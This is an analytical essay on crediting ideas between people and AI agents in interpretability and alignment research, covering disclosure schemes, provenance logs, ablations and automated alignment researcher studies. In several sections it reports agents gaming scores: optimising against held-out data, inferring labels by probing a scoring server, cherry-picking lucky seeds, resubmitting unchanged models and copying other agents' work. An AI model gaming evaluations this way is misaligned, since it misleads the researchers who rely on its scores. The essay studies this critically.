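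The breakdown by stage is more relevant to who had the ideas. Bianchi and colleagues report that people were more involved in developing hypotheses and designing experiments, while AI systems worked more independently on analysis and writing. We would expect this if AI mostly executes research, but the stages only partly separate ideas from labour. The second stage combines deciding what to test with writing the code. If a researcher designs an experiment in an hour and an agent spends two days implementing it, the right category depends on whether "contribution" means time or ideas, which each author has to decide.

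The authors also had a reason to credit AI with a high share of the work, because the conference was for AI-led research. Their complaints about AI are therefore more informative than their grades. Some wrote that the AI system had "struggled to generate novel or complex experimental ideas" beyond the templates it had, a complaint they would not have gained by inventing. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist, but authors submitting to an ordinary journal would probably be under pressure to understate AI's share, so the same questions could produce very different answers.

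### What an autonomy level reveals

Autonomy scales replace a set of percentages with a single grade. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, defines five levels by who controls, executes and validates the work. At L0, people do everything. At L1, AI helps with limited tasks such as searching and drafting. At L2, AI carries out substantial parts of the research and people verify the results. At L3, AI coordinates most of the workflow and people intervene when something goes wrong. At L4, routine research no longer needs people. The survey places OpenHands, a coding tool, at L2 alongside The AI Scientist, which generates its own research ideas, because people still have to judge what both systems produce. An L2 grade therefore doesn't show whether AI supplied the hypothesis.

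The same number can also mean opposite things on different scales. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted mathematics and machine learning, Level 4 is the highest level, but the researcher still brings an idea or at least a well-posed question. On a scale for experimentation in *ZGCM-1* (2026), AI at L4 works from objectives that people supply, and it identifies research questions only at L5. But an L4 system in *AutoResearch AI* would formulate its own research problems, and at Level 4 of Caparelli Piochi's scale, "core findings originate from AI". If a paper reports "Level 4 autonomy" without naming the scale, readers cannot tell from the label who had the idea.

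Another problem with Caparelli Piochi's scale is that it assumes autonomy and intellectual contribution increase together. At Level 2, AI suggests options and a person decides. At Level 3, it generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and a person validates them. The chat assistant in the earlier failing-probe example fits Level 2 on autonomy but Level 3 on intellectual contribution. Classifying the system doesn't help either. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes assistants, agentic systems, self-driving laboratories and "AI Scientists", which combine every step from generating hypotheses to revising them. These classes describe what a system can do, but a capable system can be used throughout a project just to test its operator's idea.

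Tian and Narayanan avoid some of these problems by grading each activity on its own scale. Besides the origin of the question, they grade how people and AI worked on the solution (a direct prompt, a sustained exchange or an automated loop), who checked the reasoning, and who wrote the final account. They recommend disclosing AI assistance at each stage, and they use an asterisk to mark grades that they inferred and the authors had not stated. This approach would suit interpretability, although the grades for checking would need to cover rerunning experiments as well as reading proofs. The solution scale also doesn't record who had the decisive idea, which in a sustained exchange could be either the person or the AI.

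### Interaction cards and certificates

The researchers behind Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, proposed attaching a "human–AI interaction card" to a result to summarise the exchanges between people and the system. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits Aletheia with producing the mathematical content of a paper "without any human intervention", but also reports that the research team gave it the task of calculating certain quantities, called eigenweights, for all the classical groups. When Aletheia worked through 700 open problems, AI screened the candidate answers and human experts then judged whether they were correct and new. A card listing these steps would show that people chose the eigenweight problem and made the final selection from the 700. The card would still be a summary written by people with an interest in the result, so readers would also need access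 to the transcripts.

Lu and colleagues propose a certificate that does not rely on the authors' honesty. Reviewers would first judge the quality of the work as they do now, without regard to who or what produced it. They would then grade the human contribution by comparing the paper with what the best automated pipeline could have produced at the time of submission. Category A is work that a pipeline could have produced, B is work that needed human direction at identifiable stages, and C is work whose formulation was beyond any current pipeline. To give reviewers a benchmark, each venue would run the best pipelines on agreed problems and publish the top results in reserved slots.

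This certificate measures what AI *could* have done, not what it did. A paper gets an A if a researcher thinks of an obvious experiment, such as switching off one attention head, even though no AI system was involved, and it gets a C if an agent comes up with a concept that reviewers believe only a person could have had. Lu and colleagues hold that current pipelines cannot replicate the originating idea, so their grades partly assume an answer to whether AI originates ideas. They have tried the framework only on two hypothetical submissions. Readers could still take an A as a warning not to treat a paper as evidence of human insight.

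The table compares the rules, scales and proposals by whether they separate ideas from labour.

| Scheme | What it records | Does it separate ideas from labour? |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2026 | Any use of a language model | Only if authors specify the use |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | AI that is an important or unusual part of the method | No |
| ICML, 2026 | Names of significant contributors | No |
| Agents4Science | AI's share of four stages | Partly; design and coding are one stage |
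| Interaction cards | Main exchanges between people and AI | Yes, if they include the first proposal |
| Lu and colleagues | Whether a pipeline could have produced the work | No |
| Tian and Narayanan | Question, solution, checking and writing | Yes for the question, less for later ideas |
| *AutoResearch AI* | Control, execution and validation | No |
| *ZGCM-1* | Autonomy in experiments | Only at the top level |
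| Caparelli Piochi | One level for autonomy and intellect together | No |

### What to log, and when

A *provenance record* is a dated log of who or what introduced each idea, decision and piece of work. Researchers have to keep it during the project, because most of the evidence is otherwise lost. Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a probe fails on long prompts, and the agent offers four explanations. The log needs the researcher's exact question, in case it already contained the hypothesis. It also needs all four explanations, the reasons for rejecting three of them, and who rejected them. Each entry should have a date and the model version.

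The team should log each proposal before anyone tests it, because people tend to remember successful proposals as more definite than they were and to forget the ones that failed. Before the run starts, the team should also save the agent's standing instructions and any files it can read, since either could contain an idea that the agent later puts forward. If a relevant conversation happens away from the computer, someone should write a short entry about it the same day. Otherwise, the record may credit the agent with a colleague's idea.

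The log has to include the model's replies and whatever it had stored from earlier sessions, as well as the prompts. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, the computer scientist Christoph Riedl points out that an interaction is often a conversation over several days that draws on memories the chatbot has formed. A prompt such as "try the other approach" is meaningless without that context.

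Small decisions are easy to miss. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' finding that AI may have little influence on the overall direction of a collaboration but a larger role in detailed requirements and small decisions, which users don't always recognise. In interpretability, such decisions include which layer to probe, which texts serve as the contrast, and how large an effect has to be before it counts, and any of them can determine the result. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) also objects to tracing who wrote which span of a finished text or program, because the goals are already settled by then and the trace does not show who shaped them. Both papers are about collaboration in general, so it is unknown how often agents make such decisions unnoticed in interpretability projects.

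Counting actions cannot replace recording who made which decisions. If a person suggests 300 experiments in one sentence and an agent runs them all, the agent will account for most of the actions counted. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), which links people's exchanges with an AI image editor to the parts of the picture they affected, reviews earlier research showing that people do not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

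### CreditMap

Software can do some of the recording. *CreditMap*, by Bansal and Gangwani, describes a tool that intercepts calls to a language model and saves them as entries in a ledger. The ledger extends a general web standard for describing provenance with nine AI-specific roles compatible with CRediT's. It also makes tampering detectable by giving each entry *e*ᵢ a fingerprint *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably if its input changes at all. Because each fingerprint depends on the previous one, changing an old entry also changes every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recompute them all, so the chain is more convincing if an outsider holds a dated copy of the latest fingerprint.

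Bansal and Gangwani first compared the roles that CreditMap and CRediT could express in 45 recorded sessions. CreditMap captured an average of 6.7 distinct roles per session and CRediT 4.7, and converting CreditMap's records to CRediT lost three distinctions per session. This shows that CRediT is too coarse for work with AI, but not that CreditMap's roles were correct, since a scheme with more roles will almost inevitably capture more of them.

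A second test used 250 provenance questions with known answers. Full ledgers gave 94% accuracy, compared with 72% for roles plus a timeline, 68% for roles alone, 18% for CRediT and 0% for a bare statement of whether AI was used. Adding a timeline to the roles improved accuracy by only four points, which is surprising given how much depends on when an idea first appeared. The gain presumably depends on the mix of questions, and a benchmark about the origins of hypotheses might show a larger gain.

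The weakest evidence is about whether readers would trust such a ledger. Four language models simulated the 192 "reviewers", who rated attribution far fairer with CreditMap (an effect of 3.31 standard deviations) and trust moderately higher (0.55). Bansal and Gangwani call the smaller effects on rigour, reproducibility and overall recommendation exploratory until someone repeats the study with people. The same caution should apply to the fairness result, since effects that large are rare in studies of people.

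CreditMap adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per event, so the computational overhead of logging is negligible. Making the ledger complete is harder, because a tool that intercepts calls to a model will miss conversations between colleagues, ideas from papers and anything a researcher typed into a different chatbot. Even an unaltered ledger can therefore give the wrong origin for an idea.

### Freezing the write-up before the results

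A dated proposal can be so vague that almost any result would seem to confirm it. An agent might suggest that a probe's failure has "something to do with position", and after the experiment a researcher might refine this into a precise claim about how the model encodes token positions. Without a record of the proposal's exact wording from before the experiment, the team could credit the precise claim to either the agent or the researcher.

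Researchers can prevent this by freezing the write-up of a method before they see its results. They write down the hypothesis, the procedure, the metric and the results that would count against the hypothesis, then save a copy that nobody can change without leaving a trace. They record any later change in a dated amendment. Medical researchers and psychologists do something similar when they preregister a study. In an interpretability project, an agent could explore one set of prompts freely, freeze its write-up, and then run the decisive test on prompts that neither it nor the researchers had examined.

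Freezing a write-up before the decisive test records what the idea was, but not who had it. That usually depends on the exploratory stage, which the team has to log separately. Agents also make freezing easier to abuse. An agent can run a small version of an experiment in minutes, so a write-up frozen before the official results may still have been written after the first ones. An agent can also freeze 50 write-ups, and the team can then present only the one that succeeded. Publishing the number of frozen write-ups and the complete list of earlier runs would expose both problems.

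### Why people misreport AI's part

Lu and colleagues note that disclosing AI's help currently brings researchers stigma and uncertain liability without any reward. Caparelli Piochi adds that barring AI systems from authorship, without any other way to credit them, encourages researchers to hide what AI contributed and claim full credit. Companies that sell agents and authors at a venue for AI-led science have an incentive to overstate AI's contribution instead. A declaration is more credible when it goes against its author's interests, as when a company admits that a person supplied the key idea.

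Honest authors can also misattribute contributions. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember which work they created with AI and which without it. The confusion can begin during the conversation, and authors cannot disclose an influence they did not notice. Kashif Imteyaz, one of Riedl's colleagues, told Northeastern Global News that when someone develops an idea back and forth with ChatGPT, it becomes very hard to tell "what is yours" from "the whisper from the agent". Riedl's group also warns that an AI tool that tidies up meeting notes may restructure an argument in a way that changes who appears to have had the key ideas, so a team should keep the raw notes.

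People also seem to give an AI partner less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025) found this in a survey of 155 knowledge workers. *When No One Owns the Judgment* reports that, in studies of this kind, credit also depends on the type and amount of the contribution and on who took the initiative. If interpretability researchers do the same, their declarations will understate AI's part even when they remember everything and are honest. The survey covered co-created work in general, so the size of the bias in research is unknown.

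An outsider could reduce the bias by grading the contributions from a log with the names hidden. The grader would decide who originated the hypothesis before learning which contributor was the AI system. Writing style might reveal which one it was, but paraphrasing the entries would help. As *When No One Owns the Judgment* points out, even an accurate trace cannot establish whether AI's involvement should reduce a person's professional credit, which depends on the norms of the field.

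### Logs that nobody can read

Agents produce far more material than a person can check. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety research organisation, ran groups of four to six Claude agents on alignment tasks for about 16 hours at a time. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. In one run, which involved teaching a model bundles of invented concepts, the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. Closer analysis showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's, another had begun optimising directly against the held-out score, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical configurations to benefit from random variation.

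In a list of submissions, the copied hypothesis would appear under the second agent's name, and a reader would need the full log to discover that another agent had proposed it first. People can also underestimate what agents contributed. The researcher had dismissed one open-ended run, but analysis found stretches of real research in it. In one of them, an agent collected data from an online forum and analysed it.

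The researchers found these episodes by copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy what it was trying to do. A language model then scored how well the agent's goals matched the researcher's intentions. This makes a long log easier to search, but an agent can give a false answer, so the records of its actions are better evidence. Those records are also hard to read. In another run, the agents' descriptions of their work gradually filled with private abbreviations until people could barely follow them. This evidence comes from only three case studies of alignment tasks with scores to maximise. Interpretability agents produce similar logs, so volume will probably be a problem there too, but the amount of score-chasing may differ.

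A team could make the ideas easier to find by requiring each agent to submit written instructions rather than finished code. A second agent, with no access to the first one's log, would implement the instructions, and the score would depend on the result. The first agent would then have to state its idea clearly enough for others to use. A reviewer could read 200 short proposals instead of 200 transcripts, although the proposals would not show where the agents got their ideas.

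It is unclear how well people can work out who originated each idea in a project, even from a complete log. Riedl and his colleagues planned an exercise on this for a workshop in Salt Lake City in October 2026. Participants receive a finished report, its earlier drafts and every exchange the team had with AI, then try to work out who came up with what. An interpretability group could run the same exercise on a project whose history it already knows, and measure how often outsiders identify the source of an idea correctly.

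### Whether the finished text gives AI away

Poor records would matter less if the final text reliably showed how an idea arose. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 70 one-page research proposals by student teams, 36 from teams that had worked with AI and 34 from teams that had worked only with other people. All addressed assigned questions in machine learning or language processing.

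To train a classifier, Chen and colleagues took 1,000 human-written papers and had GPT-4.1 write two descriptions of a method for each paper's research question. For one description, the model received information from the paper, so the underlying method was a person's. For the other, it received only the question and devised its own method. Because GPT-4.1 wrote both, the classifier had to rely on differences in the method rather than in prose style.

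On the students' proposals, the classifier was right about 66–67% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing "worked with AI". If it is equally accurate for both kinds of team, classifying a proposal as "worked with AI" roughly doubles the odds that the team used AI, for example from even to two to one. This evidence is far too weak to support a claim about a particular paper. The accuracy figure is also uncertain, because the 70 proposals were first and revised versions from only 35 teams. The two kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so the classifier may have picked up some differences between topics.

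Even a perfect classifier of this type would show only that a team had worked with AI, not whether the AI polished a person's hypothesis or supplied one that a person then wrote up. Tools that detect AI-written prose are no better for this purpose, and some detect it poorly. Lu and colleagues cite a classifier from OpenAI that recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Newer detectors may be more accurate, but they would still classify the wording rather than the origin of the ideas.

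### A model disclosure

A useful disclosure lists who supplied each part of the result, the number of rejected proposals and what the team did not record. The following statement is invented, including the paper, people and results it describes.

> This invented example is a disclosure statement for the paper "Why a truthfulness probe fails on long prompts". Adeyemi posed the question. On 3 March, before any experiments, an AI agent proposed 14 explanations, one of which was that the probe partly reads token position. No earlier entry in our log contains this hypothesis, and none of us remembers suggesting it. Adeyemi chose three of the 14 because they took the fewest resources to test, and we report all three results. The agent suggested moving the same sentence to different positions, and Brandt added a control with neutral text. Brandt chose the metric. The agent wrote and ran all the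 code, and Brandt reran the main experiment independently. The agent first interpreted the result as confirming the hypothesis for all layers, but Brandt restricted the claim to layers 8–12. We froze the hypothesis, method and metric on 9 March, before testing a second model, and made one dated amendment. This was our only frozen write-up. We did not record two conversations in February. The agent could search the web, so it may have found the hypothesis in existing work. Sato, who is not an author, compared this statement with the full transcripts and found one error, which we corrected.

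## Rerunning the work without human guidance

A provenance record can show that a person proposed an idea before an agent did, but not whether the project needed the person's proposal, since the agent might have had the same idea an hour later. Researchers can test this with an *ablation*, which means rerunning the project without the person's contribution to see what difference it made.

An ablation doesn't change who originated the idea. If a researcher suggests a hypothesis, and agents working without her reach it in nine reruns out of ten, she still originated it in the original project. But her name in the log is then not evidence that agents can't produce such hypotheses. The ablation also doesn't rule out that the agents remembered the hypothesis from published work.

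### What people give an agent

Human guidance comes in at least six forms. For each form, the table gives an example from an imaginary project on sparse autoencoders and describes a rerun without that guidance.

| Form | Example | Rerun without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why do some features respond to unrelated texts? | The agent gets the name of the field and chooses a question |
| Direction | Look at how the encoder selects features | The agent gets only the question |
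| Specific idea | Replace the encoder with this ten-step algorithm | The agent gets only the direction |
| Workflow | Propose, plan, code, test and analyse, in that order | The agent decides what to do next |
| Metric | Share of known features recovered | The agent proposes its own measure |
| Literature | A survey of dictionary-learning methods | The agent has no survey and no web access |

Research that people call autonomous usually includes several forms of human guidance. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) describes agents that worked on matching telecom support tickets. Each "autonomous" campaign began with documentation, a dataset, code, an evaluation pipeline and baselines that people had designed, and a researcher decided when to stop. The paper acknowledges that its comparison with human-led research is not controlled.

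Even an example can steer an agent. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long project on neural network design. Partway through, people asked the agent for bolder hypotheses and gave it five example directions. The agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five. The paper counts the examples as an intervention that shaped the research, but without runs that left them out, nobody can tell which of the five directions the agent would have tried anyway.

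### Removing one thing at a time

Suppose a team wants to know what a specific idea contributes. It writes two briefings that differ only in the paragraph containing the idea, then starts ten runs with each. Every run gets the same model, tools, data, literature and number of scored attempts. The team compares the average final scores and calculates a 95% interval for the difference:

*d* ± *t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)

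Here *d* is the difference between the averages, *s* is the standard deviation of scores across runs, *n* is the number of runs per briefing, and *t* is a constant close to 2. If the idea appears to add 6 points, with *s* = 10 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from about −3 to 15. That range includes zero, so the team couldn't rule out that the idea made no difference.

Agents that share results, for example on a forum, count as one run (*n* = 1) however many there are, because one agent's lucky discovery can raise everyone's score.

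Deleting information from the prompt may not be enough to remove it completely. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) tested agents without the record of their earlier trials. An audit of a normal run had found that 57.9% of the shell commands it could analyse were aimed at the files holding that record. Agents would have looked it up, so the researchers also had to block those commands. They still had to give the agents the best code so far to edit, and code can carry ideas. Human guidance can leak in the same way, for example when a researcher's hypothesis is removed from the briefing but remains in a function name.

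A placebo helps to separate the effect of an idea's content from the effect of receiving any message. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model suggested ideas and another implemented them. Performance was about the same with an uninformative "null idea" as with no adviser, while specific ideas raised it. For instance, a small implementing model scored 25.4 alone and 28.0 with ideas from Claude Sonnet 3.5. The same control would work for ideas from people.

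Comparisons without these controls are hard to interpret. *PaperClaw* (2026) compares a fully autonomous run with one that a person steered throughout, and the same judge gave both resulting papers 7.0. Another autonomous run, which stalled before measuring anything, received 3.0. *PaperClaw* suggests that steering mainly rescues weak runs, which is plausible, but there were very few runs and they were on different topics.

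Teams can save money by starting the rerun partway through the work. *Pando* (2026), an interpretability paper, logs all 22 messages and changes people contributed during its research agent's 25.5 hours of work. According to the paper, none of them pointed the agent towards any of its nine breakthroughs. The most consequential was a nudge at 3 hours and 44 minutes to "try radical approaches", which broke a plateau of small adjustments. It contained no hypothesis, and the agent devised its next approach itself. If the team had saved the agent's state just before the nudge, they could have continued ten copies with the nudge and ten with a neutral message, then compared how many in each group escaped the plateau.

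### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The best-known ablation of research directions is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from the spring of 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave an alignment problem to a team of *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), Anthropic's name for Claude agents that propose, run and revise experiments on a problem with a numerical score.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. It is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is

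PGR = (*a* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

where *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *c* is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels, and *a* is its accuracy with the method under test. If the teacher scored 60% and a correctly trained student 80%, a method that brought the student to 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AARs running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. They could not see the correct labels, but a server returned a PGR for every set of predictions they submitted.

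The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 is weak evidence about whose ideas were better. Wen and colleagues tuned existing methods rather than trying to invent new ones, and they had far fewer hours than the agents. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction and watching the score. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

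A comparison of two teams of nine agents is more informative about the effect of guidance. People gave each agent on one team a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and gave the other team no directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished higher. Anthropic reports that the undirected team still achieved almost three times the human baseline, which puts its score below 0.69.

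Wen and colleagues also measured how varied the ideas were. Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families of methods, and the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution over these families:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of agents working in family *i*. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents are in one family, and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if each has a family to itself. The undirected agents soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. The directed agents stayed spread out. Some of that spread is built into the design, since people had sent each agent somewhere different. It is more interesting that the agents remained apart even though they could read one another's results.

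Each arm had only one team, which weakens this evidence. The researchers calculated intervals for the entropy by resampling the agents within a team, so the intervals don't measure how much a second team would have differed.

More detailed guidance appeared to make results worse. During development, agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents with none because they took untested hypotheses straight to full experiments, while the others ran a small test first. Starting from a large pool of specific ideas also led to much worse results. The ideas clustered around a few methods, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Wen and colleagues say they did not validate these findings at full scale. Claude had generated the pool in advance, so the result suggests a risk in fixing ideas too early but does not show how specific ideas from people would perform.

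The methods transferred unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. A test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, showed a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported this as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also describes the tested method as the most effective. But Wen and colleagues identify it as a different method, which estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct and had scored 0.78 on the original task. If they are right, nobody has reported how the winning method, which scored 0.97, performs in production.

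### Thirty runs with a researcher's idea and thirty without

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents benefit from a researcher's specific idea. Their AARs trained small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). Another version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

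Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gets √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline gets zero, so agents can't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

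A run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours with a shared forum and leaderboard. Before training, each AAR wrote a short paper about its method, which the system froze before any results came in. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and that the agent had not copied answers from a stronger model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

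The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains mostly held in simulated conversations and on larger models. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts in the main experiments. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result.

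For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, AAR runs closed 85% of the gap on average, and the six human proposals closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while each AAR figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

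The ablation used 60 new runs. In 30 of them, the agents received one of the researchers' ideas, while in the other 30 they chose their own direction on the same failures and models. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully and then build on it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better after a fair try. Scores in the two groups were similar.

Chen and colleagues state an important limit on this result. All the agents read the same literature, so the experiment tests whether it matters who sets the direction, not whether human ideas help. The unguided agents relied heavily on human ideas, since most of their methods built on published techniques. On deception, the best human proposal and the best AAR method had the same core idea of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

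The seeded runs were also at a disadvantage to the unguided runs because their first attempts went into someone else's idea, whatever its quality. If a good idea saves an agent ten attempts but takes ten attempts to implement, the final scores will show no benefit. A fairer test of the idea alone might give both groups working code for a first method, based on the researcher's proposal in one group and on a standard technique in the other.

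Chen and colleagues ran another experiment, closer in design to the spring study, on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five agents, and seven had a different idea for each agent. Each group's average score fell within the others' intervals, with the unguided teams slightly ahead. Giving each agent a different idea made the search more varied at first (1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea), but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team had about 0.4 bits of entropy, out of a maximum of 3.

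### Literature, sharing, rules and metrics

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the research system on the sycophancy task. The full system closed 23.3% of the gap over its first 150 scored methods. Without the shared forum, it closed 17.1%. In two other runs without internet access, it closed 29.4% with a literature review prepared beforehand and 20.7% without one.

These figures suggest that reading and sharing both help, but each comes from a single run. The run with a review and no internet did 6.1 points better than the full system, which had both. Web access may do harm, but luck is the more likely explanation, because Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the conditions did. The apparent benefit of the forum is about the same size as this gap, so it could also be due to luck.

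Restricting the agents' training methods made a much bigger difference. With no restriction, their best result on sycophancy was 26.4%. When the researchers allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, it fell to 4.5%, even though the agents could construct any examples they liked. Allowing one more technique, training the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised it to 18.7%. These were single runs too, but gaps of 14 and 22 points are harder to attribute to luck. A rule about permitted methods can determine which ideas an agent is able to have.

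The choice of metric also mattered. Chen and colleagues set up three teams of eight agents that differed only in the jailbreak benchmark used to score them. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's own benchmark. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not been scored on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. The agents found methods that generalised only when they were given better metrics, which people chose in the main experiments.

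### Whether the two studies disagree

Giving agents different directions helped a great deal in the spring study, but giving them researchers' ideas in the August study didn't. These results are compatible because the two studies gave different kinds of guidance. With a vague direction like "use interpretability tools", an agent knows where to look but still has to come up with the idea. The researchers' proposals in the August study were several detailed paragraphs long and included a training objective and data sources. In the main comparison, all five agents on a team received the same proposal, so it could not steer them in different directions.

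The unguided agents also started from different positions. The August agents had a survey organised by method, which may have given them as many research directions as a person would. The spring team's description of its agents mentions baseline code but no such survey. The August problems were also better known. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can find a standard method, and if that method is good, there is little harm in all the agents converging on it. Claude Opus 4.8 may also need less guidance than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

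The experiment with five different ideas per team is harder to reconcile with the spring result, since it also sent agents in different directions but they converged anyway. Perhaps the leaderboard led them to adopt whichever approach was winning. Or the large benefit in the spring may have been partly luck, since each arm had only one team. Repeating the spring comparison with ten teams per arm would settle this, at a cost of around $360,000 (about $18,000 a team).

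### "No difference found" is not "no effect"

Even with 30 runs in each arm, the August study doesn't show that a researcher's idea is useless to an agent. Suppose the scores of similar runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented but plausible figure. By the formula above, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±5 points. Even if the two averages were identical, the idea could still raise or lower scores by as much as 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 2 points, the researchers would need about 390 runs in each arm.

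The figures for individual failures are even less certain. Jailbreaks had seven runs per arm, which gives an interval of about ±12 points under the same assumption. Power seeking had one run per arm, which is too few to calculate an interval.

Effects can also cancel out in an average. Each of the 30 ideas had its own run, and some were surely better than others. If the best ten ideas added 9 points each, the worst ten subtracted 9 each and the rest did nothing, the average effect would be zero. A laboratory that could recognise the best ten in advance would still gain from using them. Detecting such differences would require several runs with each idea and matched runs without it.

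Score ceilings can also hide the value of an idea. On reward hacking, unguided agents closed 96% of the gap, so even an excellent idea could add at most 4 points to the final score. The idea might still save many hours, so a comparison should include how quickly each arm reaches a given score.

To claim that guidance makes no practical difference, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. The August evidence supports a more limited but still important conclusion, that agents did not need a detailed idea from an experienced researcher to do well on problems with good benchmarks and a substantial literature.

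### Taste or variety

Critics of automated research often say that models lack research taste, the ability to sense which untested ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues reply that if we judge taste only by the results of the chosen directions, it is debatable whether researchers need taste "or just diversity". Anthropic's summary adds that agents may be able to make up for poor taste by running so many experiments, each needing few resources, that they find what a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen.

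If one idea in a hundred is good and an agent tries 150 independent ideas, it has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one good idea. If one in a thousand is good, the chance is about 14%. The ideas must be varied, because 150 versions of the same idea are not independent attempts. On this view, taste increases the share of good ideas, and an agent with less taste can compensate by making more attempts, as long as each one takes few resources and there is a reliable score for identifying the successes.

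The evidence that variety improves results is mixed. *FML-bench* (2025), which tests agents on machine-learning research tasks, found that agents with more varied searches tended to do better when they all used the same language model. When the agent was the same and the model changed, variety was not decisive. Chen and colleagues found no relationship between search breadth and score. On average, their agents made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, then continued improving as variety declined slightly. Early progress is usually easier, so this timing doesn't show that variety caused it. Requiring the agents to propose more novel methods also had mixed results.

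The spring study's design weakens the claim that diversity can replace taste, because people wrote the list of nine directions for weak-to-strong supervision, and choosing promising directions takes taste. A stronger test would compare three teams whose directions were chosen by experts, drawn at random from the literature, or written by another agent. If all three did equally well, diversity would be enough to replace taste.

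People may also be good at supplying variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that people working without AI produced the most varied ideas. The next most varied ideas came from having a person choose the problem and an AI system propose the solution. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, an agent instructed to make ideas bolder considerably reduced their variety. Product ideas are very different from research hypotheses, but the result is a reason not to assume that a prompt asking for bold ideas can replace a person who picks the problems.

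Defining taste by results also leaves out much of what researchers mean by it. They use taste to decide which question matters and what would count as an answer. In both AAR studies, people had made those decisions before the agents started.

### When interpretability has no score

Many interpretability projects have no equivalent of PGR. If a researcher asks how a model represents other people's beliefs, no server can score each proposed answer. She could measure how well a probe predicts the model's behaviour, how much steering changes the behaviour, or how well a reader of the explanation can anticipate the model's errors. Each measure reflects a different view of what it means to understand a model, so choosing between them is conceptual work.

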